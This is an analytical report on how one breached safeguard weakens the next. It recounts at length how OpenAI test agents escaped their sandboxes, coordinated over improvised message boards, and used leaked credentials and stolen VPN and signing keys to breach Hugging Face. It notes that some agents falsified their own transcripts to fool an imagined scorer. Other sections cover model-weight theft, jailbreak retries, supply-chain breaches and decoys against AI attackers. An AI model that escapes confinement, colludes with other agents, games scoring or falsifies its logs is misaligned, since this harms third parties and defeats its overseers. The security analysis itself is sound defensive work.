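Some of the exercises were probably impossible. There are 198 that no model has solved in any of OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the exercises that agents later discussed with each other were among them. Agents rarely gave up on an exercise, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to start probing the sandbox.

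These were the main steps, including some that agents took in earlier training and test runs:

| Date | Barrier | What its breach yielded | Later barrier this weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Separation between agents | A message board for sharing findings and credentials | All later ones, because agents could use each other's gains |
| 26 June | Limited rights on the package server | Administrator control of the server | Separation from OpenAI's internal network |
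| 8–9 July | Block on internet access | Public web pages, including leaked credentials of Hugging Face users | Hugging Face's user login |
| 10 July | Hugging Face's user login | The right to upload datasets as a real user | Hugging Face's data-processing system |
| 11 July | Data-processing system | Production credentials and control of a worker | Logins between internal systems |
| 11–12 July | Logins between internal systems | Administrator access to clusters, and VPN keys | Network barrier around private code |
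| 13 July | Protection of the package server's signing key | A way to make administrator credentials | The server's administrator login, six days later |

### From a shared login to control of the server

OpenAI had given many sandboxes the same credential for the package server. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board. The agents used only the shared credential to do this and didn't exploit any flaw.

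By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the server, relying partly on information from the board. At about that time, an OpenAI team noticed both the board and the forbidden internet use.

On 26 June, agents used the shared credential to gain administrator rights on the server. One created its own account there, which would keep working after the original credential was gone. Over the following days, agents installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server, and they posted the results on the board.

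A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The activity continued for another week, until it overloaded the server late on 4 July.

Responders discovered only then that agents had administrator control. OpenAI took the server offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaw that had let agents use it to gain administrator rights. A rebuilt server without the old messages went online on 6 July, and hacking tests resumed the next day. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders didn't yet see how significant the agents' communication was. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*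 that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

The repair closed one route to administrator rights. Agents tried again on the rebuilt server and failed until 13 July, when they found a different flaw. But the server still linked the sandboxes to each other and to the internet. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, the day after tests resumed, an agent reached an outside website.

Agents also built new message boards that day. The old notes were gone, and the agent that started the main new board didn't know about another board that agents had set up a few hours earlier. But the research model behind most of these agents had trained during the weeks when the earlier board and internet access were available. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels, and thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious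 to them later. If so, the model kept the habit even though wiping the server had deleted the messages. OpenAI's report includes no comparison with a similar model trained without the board, so it's unclear how much the habit mattered.

### From leaked credentials to Hugging Face's clusters

Once on the internet, agents looked for anything connected with their exercises. Hugging Face hosted related datasets, some private, and agents tried to open accounts there. OpenAI has found no case where they succeeded.

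On the morning of 10 July, an agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Agents could use these to act as existing users, so they no longer needed to open accounts.

Hugging Face was also rejecting some requests as automated because they came from OpenAI's servers. The agents got round this by using a sandbox that someone else had rented from the cloud company Modal. An application in that sandbox required no login, and agents had taken it over on 9 July. Modal's platform was not compromised. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes the rented sandbox as the base for the whole campaign. Schneier (2026) quotes that report's summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

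Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's data-processing system return some of its own secrets, including credentials for the company's live internal systems. That afternoon, agents ran their first command on a worker, one of the units that process datasets.

The workers run in clusters, groups of machines managed together. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters. They used a credential on a worker to get a stored secret, which worked on the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. The tool listed about 54 destinations. The agents found more credentials on other workers and eventually ran code on 41 of them.

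The secrets included keys to Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which lets an outside computer connect as if it were inside the company. Network restrictions protected the company's private code from outsiders. Late on 12 July, agents used a VPN key to connect the rented sandbox to the network, and within two hours they had copied private code. They downloaded four private repositories in all.

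### About 1,200 agents

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

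In Lohn's model of an adaptive attacker, a defence stays broken for the attacker who beat it, but here it could also stay broken for hundreds of other agents. For example, one GPT-5.6 agent took a production credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

Agents also passed on unfinished work. The agent that started the main board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same exercise and a much larger computing budget, and the newcomer later organised hundreds of others. Some agents risked ruining their own chances by running experiments to get information for the group, so even a failed attempt could help the others.

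Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Agents had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of starting the main board. But they expected a scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained that way, and they attacked Hugging Face partly to find clues about this check. OpenAI apparently ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

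Some agents learned to falsify the records of their own actions while trying to fool this imagined scorer. An agent that had escaped its container could make its transcript show a different command from the one it ran. Wijk and colleagues found such entries in about 7% of the transcripts, and all of them appeared to be small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but any safeguard that relies on transcripts is weaker if an agent can change them after escaping its container.

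The outside investigators worked at OpenAI for six days with data the company supplied. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found mistakes in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

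Their investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or anything after 13 July, so OpenAI's own report is the main evidence for what happened next.

### The key left behind

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Earlier that day, agents had used a new flaw in OpenAI's package server to steal its signing key. A server uses this kind of key to mark credentials as genuine, so anyone with a copy can make credentials the server will accept, including an administrator's.

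On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running on a different internal model, found key material left over from the earlier activity. It was in a part of the server's storage that anyone could read without logging in, along with what they needed to decrypt it and code for making credentials. They made a new administrator credential, which the server accepted. They didn't have to break the protection around the key because earlier agents had already done so.

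This resembles the thought experiment of giving a new attacker whatever an earlier breach yielded. Agents that tried to get administrator rights on the rebuilt server before 13 July failed without a key, while the agents on 19 July had one and succeeded. The comparison isn't controlled, since the models and circumstances differed, but the key almost certainly helped, because the agents used it to make the credential.

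Agents used administrator access to the package server to gain administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud. During the same run, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Stolen credentials can therefore help an attacker interfere with monitoring as well as get past barriers. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with its monitoring.

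The monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 that day, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read the secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created another administrator account. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

OpenAI still didn't know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had announced the intrusion on 16 July without identifying the model responsible. Hugging Face had investigated with an AI model on its own machines because the hosted models it first tried refused the forensic work. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI had found in its internal investigation. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have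 a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face had already revoked them, and this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation from September, found that material the agents had posted online, including stolen Hugging Face keys, was still public more than two months later. Hugging Face had revoked all of these keys in July, so they no longer worked. The signing key still worked on 19 July because OpenAI hadn't yet detected the theft and replaced it.

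### What held

Some barriers stopped agents. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained temporary credentials for a machine at Hugging Face and could read information about that machine and its worker. When it requested stored secrets and wider listings of the cluster, Hugging Face's systems denied the requests. Least privilege, the practice of giving each user, program or agent only the rights its task needs, is meant to limit access in this way. But other agents had credentials with more rights and got the secrets anyway.

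OpenAI's network controls also worked on the path they covered. On 9 July, an agent that had taken over the machine hosting its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet, and the controls blocked it. The agent then went through the package server.

Agents modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a change, but nobody merged it into the main code. Hugging Face checked its published software and found no tampering. It also reports that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the hacking exercises. That may reflect what the agents were looking for more than what they could have reached.

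Other limits on the damage had less to do with safeguards. Agents had replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's package server with one of their own, but OpenAI found no evidence that any system had loaded it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents suddenly stopped running, including every main coordinator that Wijk and colleagues had identified. The investigators suspect an outside process ended the runs, but don't know what it was.

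### Missing layers

Not every step relied on something gained in an earlier breach. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), security engineer Horatau describes the escape as an ordinary failure of isolation. The main fault, in Horatau's view, was that agents in separate sandboxes could all reach one shared component with network access. Anyone who got past that component could reach the internet, so the problem was too few layers of defense.

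The dates support this for the July escape. The agent that reached the internet on 8 July had neither the old shared credential nor administrator rights, because OpenAI had removed both. The model may have learned something from the June breach, but the agent had no login left over from it.

The package server was also a shared weakness. OpenAI relied on it both to keep agents apart and to keep them off the internet, so flaws in it could defeat both barriers. The server maker's release notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI, according to Willison's (2026) *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a note with the same title as Hugging Face's timeline.

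Gains from earlier breaches mattered much more at Hugging Face. Agents used credentials they had found earlier to get past the company's user login, the logins between its internal systems and the network barrier around its code. Someone had left the user credentials on the public internet, but only an intruder or a member of staff could have reached the VPN keys, which were inside Hugging Face's clusters.

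### The safeguards that were off

OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' conduct. It tested several of them after the incident.

The classifiers flagged the ExploitGym responses as unsafe, but this is weak evidence that they would have caught the escape. The exercises consist of hacking, so a classifier that blocks hacking would also have flagged an agent that was following the rules. That is why OpenAI had switched the classifiers off for the test.

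OpenAI also ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software setup from Codex, its coding product. In preliminary experiments, models then compromised systems outside the exercise at less than 1% of the original rate. If the same reduction had applied to the roughly 700 attackers, at most about seven would have remained. So few agents might never have built a busy message board, but a single agent found the Hugging Face user credentials and also discovered how to get secrets out of the data-processing system.

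Codex also has an optional reviewer, a second model that checks actions needing extra permissions before they run. OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run it tested. But the agents in those recordings had never faced the reviewer. They had spent days trying to fool an imagined scorer, and might have put similar effort into fooling a real reviewer. The test roughly measures the reviewer's standalone failure rate, but doesn't show how well it would work against agents that had studied it.

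OpenAI now also monitors agents' written reasoning much more widely, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about cheating and had reached the internet three days before they got any secrets out of Hugging Face. By November, the company was monitoring every internal use of models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

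The 27 June alert came two weeks before the breach, and responders traced it to the right test, yet the agents kept running. OpenAI doesn't explain why on-call staff thought it was safe to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises the company's report for including essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether earlier monitoring would have led to a different decision.

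## What does an attacker gain from a stolen model or a breached supplier?

A developer can't revoke stolen model weights the way Hugging Face could revoke the keys that OpenAI's agents had stolen. Anyone with a copy can keep running the model, and nearly all the safeguards that surrounded it remain on the developer's servers.

### What theft removes

Filters, account checks, usage monitoring and request limits all run on the developer's servers. A thief who runs the model elsewhere faces none of them, so each has a conditional failure rate of 100%. Stolen weights get a thief past every layer of the chatbot stack except one, whereas a stolen credential may get an attacker past one or two later barriers.

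The exception is the model's training to refuse, which is part of the weights, but it probably wouldn't stop the thief for long. The thief can retrain the model to comply, as people have done with many openly released models. Even that might not be necessary, since rewording requests worked almost every time on the unfiltered model that McKenzie and colleagues attacked.

Leading models refuse more reliably, but someone who steals one can keep retrying without losing an account. OpenAI's Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, success would take about 12 attempts on average. Some requests would take far more, because when one attempt at a request fails, other attempts at it are more likely to fail too. Most of the evidence on retraining models to remove refusals comes from open models, and doing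 this to a leading closed model might take more work.

A theft also has lasting effects. A developer who hears about a new jailbreak can change a filter to protect its service, but the change doesn't reach the stolen copy. The developer may not even know that a copy exists, because skilled intruders can copy weights without altering the original file, as SecurityWeek pointed out in an article on RAND's work.

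The thief still needs enough computing power to run a large model. The theft is also worth less if anyone can download a model that is nearly as good. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the widely used Chinese open models aren't powerful enough to chain together complex exploits or develop new viruses (Johnson, 2026, *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO*). If he's right, stealing a leading model would still give someone abilities they couldn't get from a free model.

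### Two ways in

A company may use both weight security and misuse filters, but an attacker only has to defeat one of them. The attacker can either get past the filters on the developer's service or steal the weights and run the model without those filters.

Suppose that in a given year there is a 2% chance that someone gets seriously dangerous help through the service and a 5% chance that a thief takes the weights. Suppose also that a thief has a 90% chance of overcoming the trained refusals. Multiplying the 2% by the 5% gives a risk of 0.1%. But that is the chance of both breaches happening, and an attacker needs only one. The theft route succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so if the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

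1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.045) ≈ 0.064

or 6.4%, which is 64 times the product. Attack graphs use the same rule when any one of several preconditions is enough.

The mistake also distorts decisions about what to improve:

| Improvement | Risk found by multiplying | Risk with two separate routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 6.4% |
| Service safeguards fail a tenth as often | 0.01% | 4.7% |
| Weight security fails a tenth as often | 0.01% | 2.4% |
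| Both | 0.001% | 0.6% |

Of the first two improvements, better weight security helps much more in this example, because theft is the more likely route and even perfect filters would leave a risk of 4.5%. Multiplication makes the two look equally good.

These figures are invented, and they assume that every thief wants to misuse the model. A government might steal one mainly to catch up with a rival. Filters matter most against ordinary users, who have almost no chance of stealing the weights, but protecting the weights may matter more against an intelligence service.

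### Code, rules and classifiers

Someone who steals a developer's source code or safeguard rules still has to attack the live service, but knows more about it. The code may show the order in which safeguards check a request and which internal services trust each other. It may also contain credentials, and the group that Mandiant calls UNC6395 searched the code it stole for them. An attacker can use a list of blocking rules to see what to avoid.

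A stolen classifier is more useful because the attacker can test attacks on it in private. SecurityWeek gives the example of a bank's fraud-detection model, where a thief could use the weights to learn how the model spots fraud and how to evade it. With a copy of Anthropic's classifier, an attacker could run the long automated search that Davies and colleagues used without being flagged, and send only the finished attack to the real service. Practicing on a substitute classifier offers some of the same advantage, but the resulting attacks work less reliably on the real one.

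Unlike stolen weights, these gains may not last, because a developer who learns of the leak can rewrite the rules, retrain the classifier and replace any exposed credentials.

Thieves may also want to know how a developer builds its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the US research institute RAND, lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge. Weights are files that a developer can keep in a few places, but know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A brief conversation can reveal some of it. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) mentions a former OpenAI engineer accused of secretly planting a recording device in a restricted conference room.

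Knowing how to train a better model could help a rival build one comparable to the original developer's, and that developer's safeguards would not apply to it. This knowledge doesn't get anyone past an existing filter.

### From LiteLLM to Mercor

Suppliers hold some of a developer's information and often have access to its systems, so an attacker may not need to break into the developer directly. A series of breaches in spring 2026 may have led from a free security tool to one of Anthropic's most restricted models. The early steps are well documented, but the account of the later ones depends heavily on one unnamed person.

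The series began with Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* reports that the hacking group TeamPCP exploited a misconfigured automated workflow at Trivy to get the token for publishing new versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* reports that the security company Datadog dates the Trivy compromise to 19 March and the LiteLLM compromise to 24 March.

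TeamPCP used the token to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM as if they were ordinary updates. These versions collected passwords, cloud credentials and keys for AI services from the computers that installed them. They were available only for hours, but developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, according to the security company Snyk.

One victim of the LiteLLM attack was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others. Mercor told Nolan (2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Hartman (2026, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*) called Mercor the first confirmed victim to come forward.

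The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, and published samples that appeared to include internal messages and support tickets. When Nolan wrote in early April, it wasn't clear how the gang had got the data, and Mercor had not confirmed losing any. Reports that the data included details of customers' secret AI projects were also unconfirmed.

### From Mercor to Mythos

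On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected companies because of the model's hacking abilities. The group reportedly gained access on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and on documents it had seen. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the person supplied screenshots and a live demonstration.

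According to a passage from Bloomberg's report that Slashdot reposted, the unnamed person already had permission to use some Anthropic models through contract work evaluating them for another company. The group got into Mythos after guessing its online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. The person said the breach at Mercor had revealed details of that format.

Anthropic confirmed only part of this. In a statement to PYMNTS on 22 April, reported in *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, the company said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had found no evidence that the activity extended beyond its suppliers or affected its own systems.

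| Link | What the companies involved confirmed | What remained unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy to LiteLLM | Attackers compromised both | – |
| LiteLLM to Mercor | The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | How Lapsus$ got the data it advertised, and whether all of it was real |
| Mercor to the location format | Nothing | Whether Mercor's data revealed the format, as the unnamed person said |
| Location format to Mythos | Anthropic was investigating reported access through a supplier | How the group got in, and whether it needed Mercor's data |

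Some retellings are more definite, such as Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which states that Anthropic was breached because of the breach at Mercor. That may be too strong even if the unnamed person's account is accurate. Someone who already evaluated Anthropic's models had probably seen how the company named their locations, and the forum's members also used bots to look for such details on public sites like GitHub. Mercor's data helped only if the group couldn't have guessed the location without it, or would have taken much longer, and there is no public evidence either way.

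The contractor's access was probably more important. According to the unnamed person, a login meant for evaluating some models also worked on Mythos, which its holder had no permission to use. That left Mythos protected mainly by its hidden address, which is a weak barrier against people whose hobby is finding unreleased models.

The group had access to a running model but not, as far as anyone has reported, to its weights. This seems to have affected how the group used it. The person told Bloomberg that the members avoided prompts about hacking and built simple websites instead, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. With a stolen copy, they wouldn't have had to worry about being noticed that way. Anthropic could also cut off their access once it found the route, though they reportedly still had it at the time of Bloomberg's story (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's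 AI model Mythos*).

### A faster way into Anthropic

A test in October 2026 helps show what an attacker can gain from a breached supplier. Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup, was taking part in an Anthropic programme that rewards researchers for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic says Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying to breach its software directly and failed. Cathedral says its AI agents then took less than 12 hours to find ways to sensitive information through flaws in other companies' business software. Yildirim describes both accounts, drawing on Washington Post reporting.

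Anthropic confirmed that the researchers got into a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems. It said they did not reach users' conversations, source code or model weights, and accused Cathedral of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says the paths led to meeting transcripts, salaries and Slack messages. Staff messages can contain credentials and technical know-how that could help with a later attack, but neither company has said that these messages did.

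The weights may have been safe because the barriers between Anthropic's business systems and its models held, or because the researchers never tried to reach the weights. Without knowing which, outsiders can't use the test to estimate how often a breach of an ordinary business system would lead to the weights.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) is the usual starting point for deciding how well to protect a model. It describes 38 ways of attacking weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. A system at SL1 can withstand amateurs, and one at SL3 can withstand criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. SL5 is for a developer that is a top-priority target of the most capable states.

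Nevo and colleagues advise developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely controlled systems, give fewer people access to the weights, and harden the interfaces through which staff and software use the model. Each measure reduces the number of first breaches that could lead to the weights. The levels don't come with probabilities, so a developer can't use its level to find a figure like the 5% in the earlier example.

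Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five similar levels for protecting know-how, with compartmentalisation as the central principle. Few people or systems should hold a complete insight, so that a breach of one reveals only part of it. The third level adds formal classification of secrets, divided networks and checks on suppliers. The top two could require isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Researchers might find these measures hard to accept because they rely on discussing ideas freely.

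Some developers' practices have been well short of the higher levels. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines and laptops, but expected this to become rarer. The measures Anthropic lists for protecting its weights, such as fewer accounts with standing access, fit RAND's advice. But in the October 2026 filing that Johnson describes, the company acknowledged it had gone ahead with projects despite "known limitations or gaps in our defenses" and might do so again. It expects foreign governments and other attackers to try harder to reach its models as their hacking abilities improve.

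In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo has since proposed a national effort to reach the highest level. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) defines 43 controls for that level, with a target date of 2028 or 2029. Its first version focuses on buildings, hardware and staff, because developers have to plan them years ahead.

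## Does a breach also help the defender?

A breach can also alert the defender, who may strengthen the next safeguard before the attacker gets through it. That safeguard's failure rate after the first breach could then be lower than its standalone rate, and multiplying the standalone rates would overstate the risk that both fail.

Each stage an attacker passes also gives the defender another chance to notice the attack. This is the strongest argument against worrying about what attackers gain from a breach, and it goes further than the kill chain model, in which blocking any one stage is enough to stop an attack. But noticing helps only if the defender acts before the attacker has used what they gained.

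### A race

After a breach, the attacker needs time to turn the gain into the next breach, for example by finding out which systems accept a stolen credential. The defender needs time to notice the breach, work out what the attacker took and revoke it. A simple model of this race is

conditional failure rate = g × (1 − a × w)

The later safeguard's standalone failure rate is s, and its failure rate against an attacker who has the gain and whom nobody interrupts is g. The chance that the breach raises an alert that someone acts on is a, and the chance that the defender then finishes first is w. Overall, the breach helps the defender when a × w is greater than 1 − s/g, and helps the attacker when it is smaller.

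Suppose a safeguard fails 20% of the time against newcomers and 30% against attackers who learned something from an earlier breach. Attackers need 30 minutes on average to use what they learned, and 80% of breaches raise an alert that someone acts on. If both sides' times follow an exponential distribution, a common choice for waiting times, then w is the attacker's average time divided by the sum of the two averages. A team that responds in ten minutes on average finishes first 75% of the time, and one that takes two hours finishes first 20% of the time. The table applies the same response times to the login whose credential someone left in the sandbox:

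| Later safeguard | Standalone failure rate | With the gain, no response | Two-hour response | Ten-minute response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly weakened by the breach | 20% | 30% | 25% | 12% |
| Login with its credential in the sandbox | 1% | 90% | 76% | 36% |

For the slightly weakened safeguard, defenders are better off against an attacker who has just broken something than against a newcomer only if their average response time is under 42 minutes. If fewer than a third of breaches raise an alert that someone acts on, no response is fast enough to give defenders this advantage. An alert that responders see but don't act on, like OpenAI's in June, doesn't count toward that third.

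For the login, even an instant response to 80% of breaches would leave a failure rate of 18%, and the defender would have to stop about 99% of attackers to get back to 1%. Detection is still worthwhile, since the team that responds in ten minutes cuts the joint failure rate from 9% to 3.6%. But the counter-argument is much stronger when a breach gives the attacker a small advantage than when it gives them a credential that gets them past the next safeguard.

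The defender's response also has to remove what the attacker gained from the breach. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) advises replacing every password and key that an attacked web application could read, because deleting the intruder's software doesn't remove any copies the intruder made.

### How fast intruders move

The most quoted figure for attackers' speed comes from the security company CrowdStrike (2026). It measures breakout time, the time between an attacker's first access and their first move to another machine. The average was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest was 27 seconds. The average covers only financially motivated criminals, according to IBTimes UK's *Cyberattack Breakout in Just 27 Seconds*.

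The typical attacker may be slower than CrowdStrike's figure suggests, because the average includes only attackers who broke out. It leaves out those whom defenders stopped first, who tend to be slower. Suppose attackers would need an hour on average if nobody stopped them, every breach raises an alert, and defenders also take an hour on average to stop them. In the race model, the attackers who get through then have an average breakout time of only 30 minutes.

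More recent reports concern attackers who use AI. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) describes an intrusion that Microsoft investigated at an unnamed internet provider. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI, a platform built for authorised security testing. According to *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026), the attackers recovered database credentials from the first server and were reading subscriber records within about seven minutes. Within 13 minutes they had planted malicious scripts on three more servers. When a login or a network route failed, they quickly tried another.

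Those 13 minutes start at the first command Microsoft recovered, as Nexo Causal's *Microsoft descreve invasão a provedor de internet com apoio de IA* (2026) notes, so the attackers may have had access for longer. Microsoft couldn't tell how the operator and the AI divided the work. It found similar habits in seven other intrusions but couldn't link them to one operator. The 13-minute figure comes from a single case, and companies are more likely to publish striking cases.

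In October 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* warned of "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using agent frameworks, programs that organise AI agents to carry out an attack. ARTEX is an open-source framework released in July 2026. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports by Google and Microsoft that some attackers using ARTEX gained privileged access within hours of first targeting a victim. These times can't be compared directly with CrowdStrike's 29 minutes, because they start before the attacker gets in and end at a different stage of the attack.

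Human responders are too slow to stop some attacks. In one example from Mandiant's 2026 report, as summarised by SecurityBrief US, partnerships between criminal groups cut the time to intervene from hours to 22 seconds.

### Speed and noise

Fast attackers are often noisy, which makes an alert more likely. Google's analysts found that AI attack tools trade stealth for speed and leave plenty of evidence (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes more than 270 commands in an hour.

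Whether easier detection makes up for a faster attack depends on how quickly the defender responds. Suppose AI tools cut the average time an attacker needs from an hour to 30 minutes but raise the chance of an alert from 50% to 90%. A team that responds in ten minutes on average now stops the attack 68% of the time, up from 43%. For a team that averages two hours, the rate rises only from 17% to 18%.

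Some attackers may manage to be both fast and hard to spot. In *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026), Amazon executives say that attackers can blend in even when their tools leave recognisable traces. Unlike criminals, spies often try to avoid raising an alert at all, and a quick response team is little use against intruders it doesn't know about. Mandiant found that the median time intruders went undetected rose in 2025, as espionage groups and disloyal insiders favoured stealth.

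### Decoys and planted credentials

Defenders can make alerts more likely by planting things for an intruder to find. A decoy is a fake machine, file or web page that no legitimate user should need, so any contact with it is suspicious. Similarly, a planted credential looks useful to an attacker but sets off an alarm when they use it.

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the largest controlled experiment, in which 123 professional security testers each spent a day attacking a copy of the same simulated network. Every copy had 50 real machines, and about half the participants' copies also had 50 decoys, which answered scans like real machines but couldn't be broken into. The organisers warned some participants in each group that the network might contain deception.

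Participants facing decoys targeted about 23 real machines on average, compared with 32 for those without decoys. Decoys were the target of 52% of their commands that included an address. They reported about two successful exploits each, compared with 8.4 for participants who had neither decoys nor a warning. Decoys still worked on participants who had been warned about deception. These participants touched a decoy sooner, after 12 minutes on average instead of 21, perhaps because some went looking for deception.

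Participants without a warning took more than two hours on average to aim their main attack tool at a particular real machine. A defender who acted within an hour of the first decoy alert would often have acted before then. But the network had no live defenders, so the experiment measured alerts and wasted effort, not whether defenders would have responded in time.

Two smaller pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. *The Moonraker Study* (2020), another controlled experiment with people, found that deception on the machines themselves was effective at preventing a data theft. *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* (2023) cites an experiment in which web decoys detected 67% of 150 participants, with few false alarms.

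### Decoys against AI attackers

Researchers have since tested decoys on AI attackers, though in smaller and different experiments. In *Perry*, Singer, Saquib and colleagues (2025) ran an attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet ten times with decoys and ten times without. It stole data in two of the runs without decoys and in none of the runs with them. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the attacker also spent about 90% of its commands on decoy machines, which is much stronger evidence that they distracted it.

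Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, separated the benefit of a planted credential from the benefit of fixing the weakness it replaced. A small AI model attacked a mock records service in 20 sessions for each of three versions:

| Version of the service | Sessions in which the model took the records | Sessions in which the service cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging page leaks a real key | 20 of 20 | 0 |
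| No leak | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| The page offers a planted key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key stopped the attack, and the planted key only helped detect it. Where the bait was placed also mattered. In an earlier trial with another small model, Ghifiardi left the real leak in place and put decoys beside it. The model ignored the decoys and took the records in six requests.

Automatic responses can be fast enough to cut off these attackers. In a cloud test, Ghifiardi gave the attacking program a valid key and then had it log in to a decoy. The service refused the key within about 0.3 seconds of the login attempt, and all 100 requests from another client still went through. In a trial with several AI agents, those that used a planted key lost access to the service 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it.

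Legitimate AI agents may touch decoys, contrary to the usual assumption that legitimate users never do. In Ghifiardi's trials, one legitimate agent already had the correct key but used a planted one it found instead, and lost its access. A temporary block is safer than a permanent ban if a company's own agents might make the same mistake.

Roh and colleagues tested stronger attackers. They had an AI model read each web application's source code and plan decoys for it. Once a visitor touched a decoy or attacked a part of the application that the plan had marked as risky, a router sent all their further requests to an isolated copy of the application. Claude Opus 4.8 compromised the real application in 26 of 40 tasks without the defence and in 5 with it. ARTEX did so in 20 of 40 tasks without the defence and in none with it, although nine of the 40 defended tasks produced no valid run. On 20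 new tasks, ARTEX went from 15 compromises to none.

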